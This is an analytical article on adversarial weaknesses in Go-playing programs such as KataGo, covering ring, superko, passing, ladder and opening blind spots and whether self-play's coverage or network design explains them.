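
1. White plays A. The two white stones now have one liberty, at C.
2. Black plays C and captures both.
3. White plays B and captures the black stone on C.

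The third move, White's recapture, would return the board to its position before the first move. Positional superko, which compares only the stones on the board, therefore forbids it. Black keeps the captured space and can turn it into an eye. Situational superko also takes account of whose turn it is. It would allow the recapture, because the other player is to move after three moves, but White would gain nothing by returning to the starting position.

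White can sometimes escape by first making a threat elsewhere. If Black answers it, the board has two more stones, and the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. The adversary therefore has to leave KataGo few threats.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it offered two stones for capture several times without harm. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, so another such offer there would revive a dead group. KataGo made the offer at move 344, and the group had its second eye by move 347. KataGo still seemed ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

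Wu describes the error as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, in both the policy and the value predictions. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. He says the shape occurs "with reasonable frequency in real games", but the moves usually come in a different order and superko is not involved. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless without learning the exception.

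Training may push a network only weakly to learn the exception. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the shape appears in 1% of training rows and that superko decides the outcome in one in 1,000 of those. A training window of 67.5 million rows, the estimate for KataGo's June 2022 network, would contain 675,000 rows with the shape, and the network's habit would be wrong in only about 675 of them.

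KataGo's input includes a map of the moves that superko forbids. This probably doesn't help at the time of the sacrifice, because the recapture is still two moves away and not yet illegal.

Pelrine copied the attack by hand and won against KataGo playing without search, but he failed when it used 256 and 512 visits. He could still build the shapes, but KataGo did not offer the gift. The researchers suspect that moves elsewhere on the board have to be finely balanced, so that KataGo rates the gift as the best move but does not search it thoroughly enough to find the result.

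The attack stopped working after Wu added positions from it to KataGo's training in February 2024. A mistake that lasts two or three moves probably involves far fewer variations for a program to learn than a fight around a ring.

### Triple ko and other repetitions

The superko rule prevents endless repetition. The usual example is a triple ko, in which the players fight over three kos at once. The ordinary ko rule forbids only immediate recapture, so with three kos each player can always take a different one. Each row of the table shows who holds the three kos after the move.

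| Move | Ko 1 | Ko 2 | Ko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White | White |
| Black takes ko 2 | Black | Black | White |
| White takes ko 1 | White | Black | White |
| Black takes ko 3 | White | Black | Black |
| White takes ko 2 | White | White | Black |
| Black takes ko 1 | Black | White | Black |
| White takes ko 3 | Black | White | White |

After six moves the position is the same as at the start, and neither player has broken the ordinary ko rule. If the fight decides the game, neither player can stop without losing. Under superko, White could not make the sixth move.

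Human records include nearly 60 games voided by this formation since 1967, or about one in 2,700 (0.04%) at the 3,000 professional games a year assumed earlier. Players who see a triple ko coming may avoid it, so this figure doesn't measure how often one was possible.

The only evidence for self-play is Wu's remark in *Long cycles in AI play?* that long repetitions are "still fairly rare". He linked to an example from KataGo's public run but gave no number. The other participant expected repetitions to become more common as programs improve, because a losing player who reads well will look for one to avoid defeat. Wu thought this likely but not certain, because repetitions must disappear again as play approaches perfection if one side can always win while avoiding them. He pointed to 7×7 and 9×9 boards, where a person can construct positions that force a repetition, yet repetitions never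 seem to become common in play. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* reports that differences between ko rules very rarely matter on 9×9, so the project publishes no separate opening books for them.

Searching the game files for the result "Void", as Wu suggests, would give a count of void games. The search would need to exclude games played with superko, since KataGo varies this rule. At the assumed professional rate, about 67,500 games without superko would contain 25 void results, enough for an estimate accurate to about 20%. The count would also show whether at least one kind of rare formation is as common in self-play as in professional games.

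### Passing too early

KataGo trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which suit computers because the players don't have to agree on which stones are dead. When both players pass, any stone still on the board counts as alive. A player who wants the points for an area must first capture the enemy stones in it, even if a human opponent would agree that they are dead.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained took a corner for itself and left stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if the game were over. The adversary then passed too, and it had more points under the rules used. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

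A little search mostly removes the problem. At 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of its games when it predicted KataGo's moves from the policy alone. It won 88% when it simulated KataGo's whole search, but that takes several times as much computing and becomes impractical at high visit counts.

Passing is common in Go, since every game played to the end finishes with passes. But nobody appears to have measured how often self-play reaches an ending in which an early pass loses, so the attack doesn't clearly show whether rarity matters.

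Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a rule that let KataGo pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside its own unconditionally safe territory. The patched program won 917 of 2,000 games against the unpatched one, which suggests a small loss of strength, about 29 Elo points, though Wang and colleagues judged it about as strong as before.

The rule also created a new weakness. In a seki, neither player wants to move first, and passing is the right choice. In one example at 128 visits, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to play into the seki, where it loses its stones, and it loses the game by 25.5 points. One adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, and it beat the patched program but lost to the original.

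### Ladders

A ladder is a chase, and often the first tactic a beginner learns. The attacker threatens to capture a chain, its owner extends it by one stone, and the attacker threatens it again one step further along. If the chain runs into the edge of the board or enemy stones, it dies. If it reaches a friendly stone, it escapes and leaves the attacker with a ruined position.

Ladders are common in ordinary play, at least as threats, yet many programs have had trouble with them, especially early in a game. According to Wang and colleagues, these errors are most frequent early in training and with little search, but they also occur with thousands of visits per move.

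The length of the sequence helps to explain this. Moving a chain one step diagonally takes two moves from each player, so a ladder that crosses 12 lines lasts about 48 moves. A search that adds one position per visit needs at least 48 visits along that sequence to reach the end, and it also has to compare the sequence with other moves. The stone that decides the outcome may be on the far side of the board.

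Strong players rarely play out a ladder they can see will fail. Self-play may therefore contain many positions where a ladder is possible but far fewer where both sides play one to the end. Even so, ladders are far more common than large rings.

KataGo's developers wrote a routine that works out ladders directly and fed its result to the network as input, rather than relying on extra games. They also gave the network liberty counts, because programs occasionally failed to notice that they could capture a very large group at once. Those counts did not protect KataGo from the ring attack.

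The ladder routine does not prevent every ladder mistake. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021), a forum post, shows a position from a game against Leela Zero in which KataGo relied on a ladder that did not work. About six months after that game, the highest-rated network of its size still preferred the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts (search steps). The last network from KataGo's previous training run had no difficulty with the same ladder.

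sunshower wondered whether continued training might introduce new blind spots. Wu replied that the network was misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, which he did not quite consider a blind spot. He offered to see whether the position would make a useful training example. A single position can't settle which description is better, but it does show that a later and generally stronger network can lose an ability that an earlier one had.

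### The flying dagger opening

Mi Yuting's flying dagger is a joseki, a standard sequence of moves in a corner. It can start when one player invades a corner at the point on the third line from each edge, and it leads to fights that spread quickly across the board. Some variations require one unusual move, and a player who misses it falls behind.

The flying dagger opening also appears in prominent games. In the forum thread *Flying dagger tesujis*, a contributor gives an example from the first game of a Japanese Oza title match between Kyo Kagen and Shibano Toramaru. According to the thread's first post, some lines are very difficult, or even blind spots, for programs that train without help.

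In 2020 KataGo's developers supplied that help. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which 5% to 10% of training used positions from human games and other outside material, either as starting positions or as "hint" positions. A hint marks a move that might be unexpectedly good and ensures that the search examines it more deeply. KataGo still played all the games itself, so no human judgement entered the results.

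The developers hoped the new networks handled the flying dagger much better. They also warned that the networks might be slightly weaker in games against each other, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up there. KataGo's published ratings for its third run fit this warning. Its 40-block network gained 74 Elo points between days 96 and 117, without outside data, and 3 points over the next 28 days, with outside data. But progress may have been slowing anyway, and the large gains that followed came from reducing the size of the training adjustments.

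The transformer program from the previous section was trained without KataGo's flying dagger positions. It played two games against the professional Ryan Li. *Vision transformer* reports that Li started the flying dagger at move 8 of the first game. The transformer made small errors up to move 33 and larger ones after that. Li had a considerable advantage by move 61 and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, which the transformer won by four points.

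In that rematch, the transformer gave Li a chance to start the flying dagger at move 11, and he declined. One instance is weak evidence, but it suggests that the program did not avoid the opening in self-play either. It may have met the flying dagger many times without finding the important moves. If two copies of a program overlook the same reply, their games won't expose the mistake, however often the opening occurs. A hint can break this pattern by making the search consider the overlooked move.

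### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

The most extreme case is the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713. Ordinary self-play would never reach this position, which many players consider the hardest Go problem ever composed. Large groups in close races fill much of the board, and an early choice can matter up to 100 moves later. The main line includes a rare kind of standoff called a hanezeki. As far as Wu knew in 2019, every program almost completely failed to handle it.

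In a post for the trading firm Jane Street, which supported KataGo's development, Wu describes training a special network on the problem for a week. He started from the final network of the 19-day run and used the same 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the games started from the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, which kept the network from losing its general skill.

About one in six of the problem games started from the original position. The rest started from positions in variations that people had studied or in some of KataGo's preferred lines. The number of known positions grows steeply with each move, so choosing uniformly among them would almost always have picked one near the end of the game. Wu therefore made later positions less likely to be chosen. If there are about *b*ᵗ positions at turn *t*, giving each a weight of *b*⁻ᵗ makes every turn equally likely.

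KataGo's training did not include people's judgments of which moves were best. Wu also set komi close to the value KataGo estimated to be fair for each starting position, so that it had to find the best score and not just any winning line.

Another change, which Wu hoped to use in later runs, gave extra weight to positions where the search's choice of moves differed most from the network's prediction. It would not help if the search shared the network's mistake.

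KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics people had found, though it needed nearly the whole week to find one of them, a strange move known as the guzumi. It also suggested new moves along the main line. The best human solution gave Black a win by 3 points, while KataGo's line gave White a win by 2, or at least by 1.

Thomas Redecker, who had studied the problem for years, and his colleagues tested the 2019 network further. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) reports that the network overestimated how long Black could safely delay the guzumi. It also failed to avoid a triple ko that would leave the game without a result. A more highly trained network from December 2020 still fell into the triple ko if Black delayed the guzumi, but it handled the fight better after extra training on that position.

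They then tried a line with the same moves in a different order. KataGo made errors in about half of a series of games starting from this line, and more search did not reliably reduce them. The results improved greatly after those games were added to the training data, though some errors remained. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, an independent developer, Friday9i, spent close to a year training one of the strongest publicly available networks for this problem.

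The Hatsuyoron run shows that rarity alone did not make these shapes impossible to learn. The same program and training method that had failed on the problem learned it well after enough games from that kind of position. But those games had to make up 70% of the total, 875 times the 0.08% share that KataGo first gave to rings, and the network was still unreliable in lines it had not played often.

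Wang and colleagues constructed another position that would never arise in a normal game. Black has several separate groups and can always connect them. If White plays in one of the two gaps between a pair of groups, Black plays in the other. Once Black has joined the groups, it captures a large white group and wins. When KataGo plays itself from this position, Black loses 40% of the time.

The researchers think this happens because Black has to answer correctly every time over a long sequence. If Black needed 20 correct answers, an error rate of only 2.5% per answer would lose about 40% of the games. An unfamiliar position can therefore produce many losses even when the program usually chooses the right move.

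### Which weaknesses go with scarcity

A shape can be common while the situation that exposes the error is rare, and the table separates the two.

| Weakness | How common the shape is | What self-play may lack | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | Fairly common, according to Wu | Cases in which superko decides the result | Seeded games and more search |
| Triple ko | About 1 in 2,700 professional games, on an assumed total; "fairly rare" in self-play | Most kinds of triple ko | Extra training on one position |
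| Early pass | Passes end every finished game | Unknown | A fixed rule or a little search |
| Ladder | Common | Long ladders that both sides play out | A hand-written routine |
| Flying dagger | Appears in title matches | The unusual correct moves | Seeded positions and hints |
| Igo Hatsuyoron 120 | Absent from ordinary play | The whole position | A special training run |

Ladders are the clearest evidence that a program can struggle with a common shape. The flying dagger also suggests this, because both players in self-play can repeat an opening without finding its best moves. Igo Hatsuyoron 120 completely fits the explanation that programs struggle with shapes because they are rare, but the gift attack fits it only if one counts just the cases in which a normally harmless shape becomes dangerous.

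Rare situations are also not always dependable weaknesses. Wang and colleagues mention mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Training does not usually include this strategy, and it sometimes beats programs. But it does not win consistently, because a program has most of the game to find a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

The length of the sequence also seems to matter. KataGo's search can overcome the gift because the loss follows within two or three moves. A ladder or a fight in Igo Hatsuyoron 120 may take dozens of moves to resolve, so more search helps less reliably. Large rings are rare and can also take many moves to resolve, which may be why they remained a weakness even at millions of visits.

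These cases are also a biased sample. People noticed them because a program lost or made an obvious mistake, and nobody has compiled a matching list of rare shapes that programs handle well. These cases can show that rarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a weakness, but not how often a rare shape leads to one.

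## Whether strong play avoids these shapes or self-play never explores them

Unsettled rings could be rare in self-play because strong players seldom let a ring form, or because rings form fairly often but neither player attacks them. The existing estimates can't distinguish these cases because each one combines a chain of events into a single number.

### From a ring to a captured ring

A game teaches the network most about a ring's danger when a ring forms, the opponent surrounds it closely enough to threaten it, and the capture follows. The share of games with a captured ring is the product of three factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

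$$P(\text{captured}) = P(\text{forms}) \times P(\text{surrounded} \mid \text{forms}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{surrounded})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ring forms in 1 game in 200 and the opponent seriously surrounds 1 ring in 50. Then 1 game in 10,000 has a surrounded ring. The result is the same if a ring forms in 1 game in 5,000 and opponents surround half of them. The table applies both pairs of rates, along with invented capture rates, to the roughly 36 million public KataGo games from before December 2022.

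| | Rings form often but few come under attack | Rings seldom form but many come under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a ring | 180,000 (1 in 200) | 7,200 (1 in 5,000) |
| Games with a surrounded ring | 3,600 (1 in 50 of those) | 3,600 (half of those) |
| Games with a captured ring | 2,700 (three quarters of those) | 360 (a tenth of those) |

Counting only surrounded rings would give 3,600 in both cases, so it can't settle the question. Wu's estimate doesn't settle it either. It includes every ring whose safety isn't otherwise guaranteed, whether or not anyone attacks it, so it falls somewhere between the first two rows.

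### Why strong players seldom make a ring

A ring has enemy stones inside it. In the middle of the board, that usually means the opponent has either made a living group there or abandoned some stones. Living groups in the centre are uncommon because eyes are easier to make near the edge, and strong players don't abandon stones without getting something in return.

The adversary does abandon stones, and falls far behind as a result. Its victim typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' web page of annotated games, suggests how this helps the attack. The adversary stays low near the edges, so KataGo becomes very strong in the centre and ignores several moves that later close in on its ring. In an even game the centre is still contested, and a player who ignored those moves would soon be behind.

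Human play gives some support to this explanation. Humans understand rings well, and according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time. Yet rings with an uncertain fate also seem to be very rare in human games, so a low rate in self-play is not in itself evidence of a problem.

But competent play doesn't explain why a losing program never tries a ring on purpose. KataGo plays its training games to the end, so a player that is far behind may have a hundred moves left to try something desperate. There is little reason to set the trap for a strong human, who would see it. In self-play, though, the opponent is another copy of a network that falls for it, and the reward would be very large. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists 16 analysed games in which KataGo used 1,600 visits. The adversary won them by 27.5 to 154.5 points, with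 a median of 92.5.

In self-play, the program neither won many games with the ring attack nor learned to defend against it, although the attack was available to both players in every game on a large enough board. Wang and colleagues had expected self-play to find any easily discovered exploit and so make the program immune to it. If the program had found the ring attack, it would have won many training games with it, and training would then have favored learning to defend against it.

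### Rings that neither side attacks

KataGo certainly misjudged rings, but it is less certain that this is why its games contain few ring fights. One reason to suspect a shared blind spot is that the same network plays both colours.

Suppose a black ring closes and White could capture it with careful play, but the network rates it as safe. On White's turns, the search spends few visits on the moves that would surround the ring, because they have a low policy probability and don't improve the evaluation. On Black's turns, protecting the ring doesn't improve the evaluation either. Both sides play elsewhere, the ring survives, and the final result and the ownership map record it as alive.

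The network's prediction was correct for the games it trains on. If π stands for the way the network plays, its value prediction moves towards

$$V^{\pi,\pi}(s) = \Pr(\text{Black wins from } s \text{ when both players use } \pi)$$

Black's safety against a determined attacker depends on a different quantity, the lowest winning chance that any strategy σ could hold Black to:

$$\min_{\sigma} V^{\pi,\sigma}(s)$$

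If White never attacks a Black ring in self-play, Black's chance of winning can be close to 1 in self-play but close to 0 under best play. Training adjusts the network towards the self-play value and never measures the other.

This explanation predicts that rings form and are left alone, not that KataGo avoids making them. If the network overcounts a ring's liberties, filling the last gap seems to strengthen the group, so the owner has a reason to close the ring. The opponent uses the same network and overrates the move too, so it may use a move to prevent it. The blind spot could therefore raise or lower the number of rings that form, but it should clearly lower the share that are attacked.

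Search should in principle correct the mistake. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes the usual expectation that a very large number of games and the exploration built into the search will cover enough unfamiliar positions. A commenter in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* pointed out that tree search is supposed to find the right move eventually if it can run without limit.

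In practice, finding the correct move takes far more search than self-play uses. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo searched positions from five games with 1 billion visits and still failed to find the correct move. A full search in KataGo's self-play uses at most about 1,000 visits.

The page also gives KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning during a game it played with 4,096 visits per move. The estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and above 99% again by move 254. It dropped below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and fell for the last time at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. KataGo first detected the danger only about two dozen moves before the capture, and it did not do so reliably. In self-play, an attacker would have to nearly surround a ring by accident before its search found the opportunity.

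Starting games from unusual positions is another way to improve coverage. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, a method that Trudeau and Bowling published in 2023. It starts some games from the opening position and the rest from a position drawn at random from a store, which contains either positions from earlier games or positions that the search examined without playing. Go-Exploit learned from fewer games than AlphaZero and became stronger in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

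A store of searched positions could contain rings that the program considered but never played. But the same network would still play both sides from those positions, so a ring that neither copy attacks would still survive. Drawing starting positions from the store at random would also leave rings as rare among them as they were in the store. The 9×9 results are weak evidence about rings, since the smallest board on which any tested adversary won with a ring was 11×11.

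KataGo's seeded games differed because they could start close enough to the capture for the search to find it. Some could therefore end with a captured ring even though both players had the blind spot.

### What the theory of self-play predicts

Wang and colleagues, citing Brown (1951) and Heinrich and colleagues (2015), note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't be exploited.

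In Brown's method, called fictitious play, a player works out the best reply on each round to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Under fictitious play it still changes its choice, but the shares of rock, paper and scissors in its history approach one third each, and no opponent can exploit that mixture.

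Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive: rock loses to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play may not converge in games like this. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so weak players may beat each other in cycles, but a player near the top should beat nearly everyone below.

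The ring attack creates a cycle that includes a superhuman program. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. This counts against the argument about transitivity but doesn't fully refute it, because the adversary and the amateurs are far below the top and Czarnecki and colleagues were describing a general tendency. The cycle also shows that a player can be at the bottom by one measure and near the top by another, which a single strength rating can't capture.

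KataGo's ratings probably wouldn't reveal such a weakness. The training site rates each network in games against a variety of other KataGo networks, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, and warns that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other. If every network in the pool has the same blind spot, none of them will exploit it.

Exploitability measures the gap directly. It is how much better the best possible opponent does against a fixed player than it would against perfect play. When two players alternate colours, perfect play gives each a 50% chance, so

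$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} \Pr(\sigma \text{ beats } \pi) - 0.5$$

Nobody can compute exploitability for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any opponent that wins provides a lower limit. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

Self-play can miss an equilibrium for two reasons, and the word "non-transitive" tends to obscure the difference between them. A program may learn a good reply and forget it while learning the next one, as in rock-paper-scissors. Or it may never find the best reply, because training takes small steps from what the network already does, whereas the theorem assumes an exact best reply.

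The evidence from rings fits the second failure better. Nobody has found an early KataGo network that could defend against rings, so there is no sign that it lost this ability as it learned other things. The nine rounds of attack and defence also showed little forgetting. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that the final adversary beat all nine defended networks, even with a lot of search. If the players had been cycling through the same strategies, some earlier defence should have stopped the final attack.

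A program can also become very strong without approaching perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs of this kind may become champions without becoming experts, especially in games where correct play depends on a pattern spread over the whole position. Their examples were impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, so the argument doesn't apply directly to Go. But a ring is a pattern of this kind, because one missing stone on the far side of the board can change how to count its liberties.

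### Self-play, the network or both

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests why self-play may be to blame. A program that plays only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may have little reason to explore. It can then settle into a way of judging groups that works in games against itself but fails badly on rings.

Networks trained only on human games also misjudged rings, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. The smaller errors of the hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* suggest that the type of network matters too.

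One of the researchers who developed the attack noted in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that some specialists consider it textbook material that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable programs, while Wu's theory puts more weight on the type of network. A commenter replied, "Why not both?" If a network can't easily learn the right response to rings in general, self-play or adversarial training may teach it a series of partial responses but never a complete one.

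Wu's theory of how the network counts liberties shows how the two causes could depend on each other. In the same discussion, he compared the suspected method to code that moves through connected points without marking the ones it has visited. Such code is easier to write and needs less memory than a correct version, and it fails only on loops.

Ordinary games so rarely distinguish this method from a correct one that even a small difference in difficulty can decide which the network learns. On this account, training on many dangerous rings would strongly favor the correct method even though it is harder, and a few rings might be enough if both methods were equally easy to learn. Wu presented this as a hypothesis without direct evidence, and new ring attacks continue to succeed, which suggests that more examples help less than the hypothesis implies.

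### Counting rings before and after December 2022

The clearest test would be to take KataGo's games that start from an empty board, from before and after it began to train on ring positions, and count how many rings form, are surrounded and are captured. A scan could treat a ring as surrounded when it has no route left to other friendly groups, isn't unconditionally alive and has fallen below a chosen number of liberties.

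After December 2022, KataGo learned to recognise at least some dangerous rings, so the two explanations predict different changes:

| Measure | If competent play kept dangerous rings rare | If neither side noticed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of games in which a ring forms | Little change | Could rise or fall |
| Share of rings that the opponent surrounds | Little change | Rises |
| Share of surrounded rings that the opponent captures | Little change | Falls, because the owner now responds |

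Other changes to KataGo could affect the comparison. According to its training site, a 60-block network began to play the games in January 2022, and the first network of a new design was ready for testing in March 2023, so the months on either side of mid-December 2022 used networks of the same size. This short period might be enough, because Wu saw large changes in KataGo's ring predictions within two months, but the full effect took longer to appear. A researcher could also count large capturing races without a ring to see whether the style of play had changed in general.

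The number of games needed to detect a change depends mostly on how often rings form. Suppose opponents surrounded 2% of rings before the change and 4% after it. If a ring formed in 1 game in 200, a million games from each period would contain about 5,000 rings, with about 100 surrounded before the change and 200 after it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. If a ring formed in only 1 game in 5,000, detecting the same change with similar confidence would take well over 6 million games from each period, more than KataGo played between December 2022 and May 2023.

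To test whether unattacked rings were vulnerable, which counts can't show, a researcher could take natural ring positions from games before December 2022 and replace the attacking player. The June 2022 network would still defend the ring, while a later network that had trained on rings, or a strong human, would attack it. If the new attacker captured many rings that had survived in the original games, the old network had been missing real opportunities. If it captured hardly any, most natural rings were safe, and competent play would better explain why they went unattacked.

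KataGo's self-play began switching to transformer networks in late August 2026, which makes a third comparison possible. The site's announcements describe these networks as stronger and more efficient, and mention training problems that the developers are trying to fix, but don't discuss rings. By autumn 2026, the run had produced more than 106 million training games, about 70 million of them since ring positions entered training. Volunteers were adding about 408,000 games a week, so six weeks would provide roughly 2.5 million. Counting rings in those games could show whether players using transformer networks form and attack them at different rates, though seeding would already have affected both types of network.

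### Training against different opponents

Self-play can miss a weakness that both players share, so training against a varied group of opponents should help expose it. Wang and colleagues and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* both suggest this approach but do not test it. One such method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly finds a mixture of players in its collection that is hard to beat, trains a new player to beat that mixture, and adds the new player to the collection. DeepMind used a related approach, a league of competing players, to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar.

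If lack of exploration is the main cause, a Go program trained from the start against a collection of players should meet the ring attack without anyone adding positions by hand, and learn a defence that holds against new versions. If the main cause is how the network learns, the program should still lose to variations of the attack after meeting it. The collection would have to include players that train only to exploit a fixed opponent, because a group of ordinary KataGo networks, all trained to win even games, might contain no player that ever surrounds a ring.

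Population methods could take a very large amount of computing. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on a newer form of fictitious play, reports that they need extra computing and give smaller returns as the population grows. When computing is limited, each new player also has to stop training early, so the population fills up with undertrained opponents. These opponents might not find the ring attack, which took Wang and colleagues' adversary more than 2,200 processor-days.

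Training against other players does not guarantee robustness either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several two-player training methods with a program that trained alone, in experiments outside Go. Most of the two-player methods were harder to exploit. But a new opponent that trained against each fixed program eventually won more than half its games against all of them, so none had come close to an equilibrium. A Go program trained against a population would need the same check before it could be called robust.

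### Go on a board whose edges join

Some players use a board whose left edge joins its right edge and whose top joins its bottom. This surface is a torus, and the game is called toroidal Go or Daoqi. *Toridal Go* (2008), a player's blog post, explains that only the rule for which points are neighbours changes. For instance, the four corners of the board form a 2×2 square.

Rings should be much more common on a board whose opposite edges are joined. On an ordinary board, a player can enclose a 3×3 area with 6 stones in a corner or 9 on a side, counting diagonal joins, because the edge completes the wall. A joined board has no edge, so enclosing the same area always takes 12 stones, which form a ring. A straight row of 19 stones across a joined 19×19 board also connects back to itself, although it encloses nothing, so any method of counting liberties that fails on loops would fail on this row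 too.

A user in *Ars Technica article about go* relayed a remark that rings are more common in Go on a board with joined edges, and asked whether KataGo should train on it. Training on this board would separate the possible causes of KataGo's weakness with rings better than seeding does, because the rings would come from both players' ordinary efforts to win. If a shortage of examples causes the weakness, a network trained this way should judge rings well. If it still misjudged them after they appeared in a large share of its games, the network type or training method would be the more likely cause.

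The forum member gcao (2022) reported in *KataGo + Daoqi = Success* that such a program, a modified KataGo, had trained for more than two weeks on about 100,000 games. It could beat gcao, a 6-dan amateur, after giving him four extra stones at the start. He judged this to be professional strength but mentioned no other opponents. The thread doesn't cover how the program evaluates rings.

Even this short run might have included many unsettled rings. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 games on a joined board had one. Then 100,000 games would include 5,000, more than the 3,600 that KataGo's 36 million earlier games would have had at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A fair comparison would use an ordinary KataGo network trained on a similar number of games and give both networks capturing races that are the same on either board.

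The modified program would need careful checks before anyone relied on the result. In gcao (2022), *More questions about supporting Daoqi in KataGo*, Wu described a possible bug: KataGo puts boards of different sizes into grids of one fixed size, so code that joins the edges of the grid would connect the wrong points on any smaller board. He advised testing that liberty counts stay correct where groups wrap around. An error there could make the network misjudge rings for reasons unrelated to how often it has encountered them.
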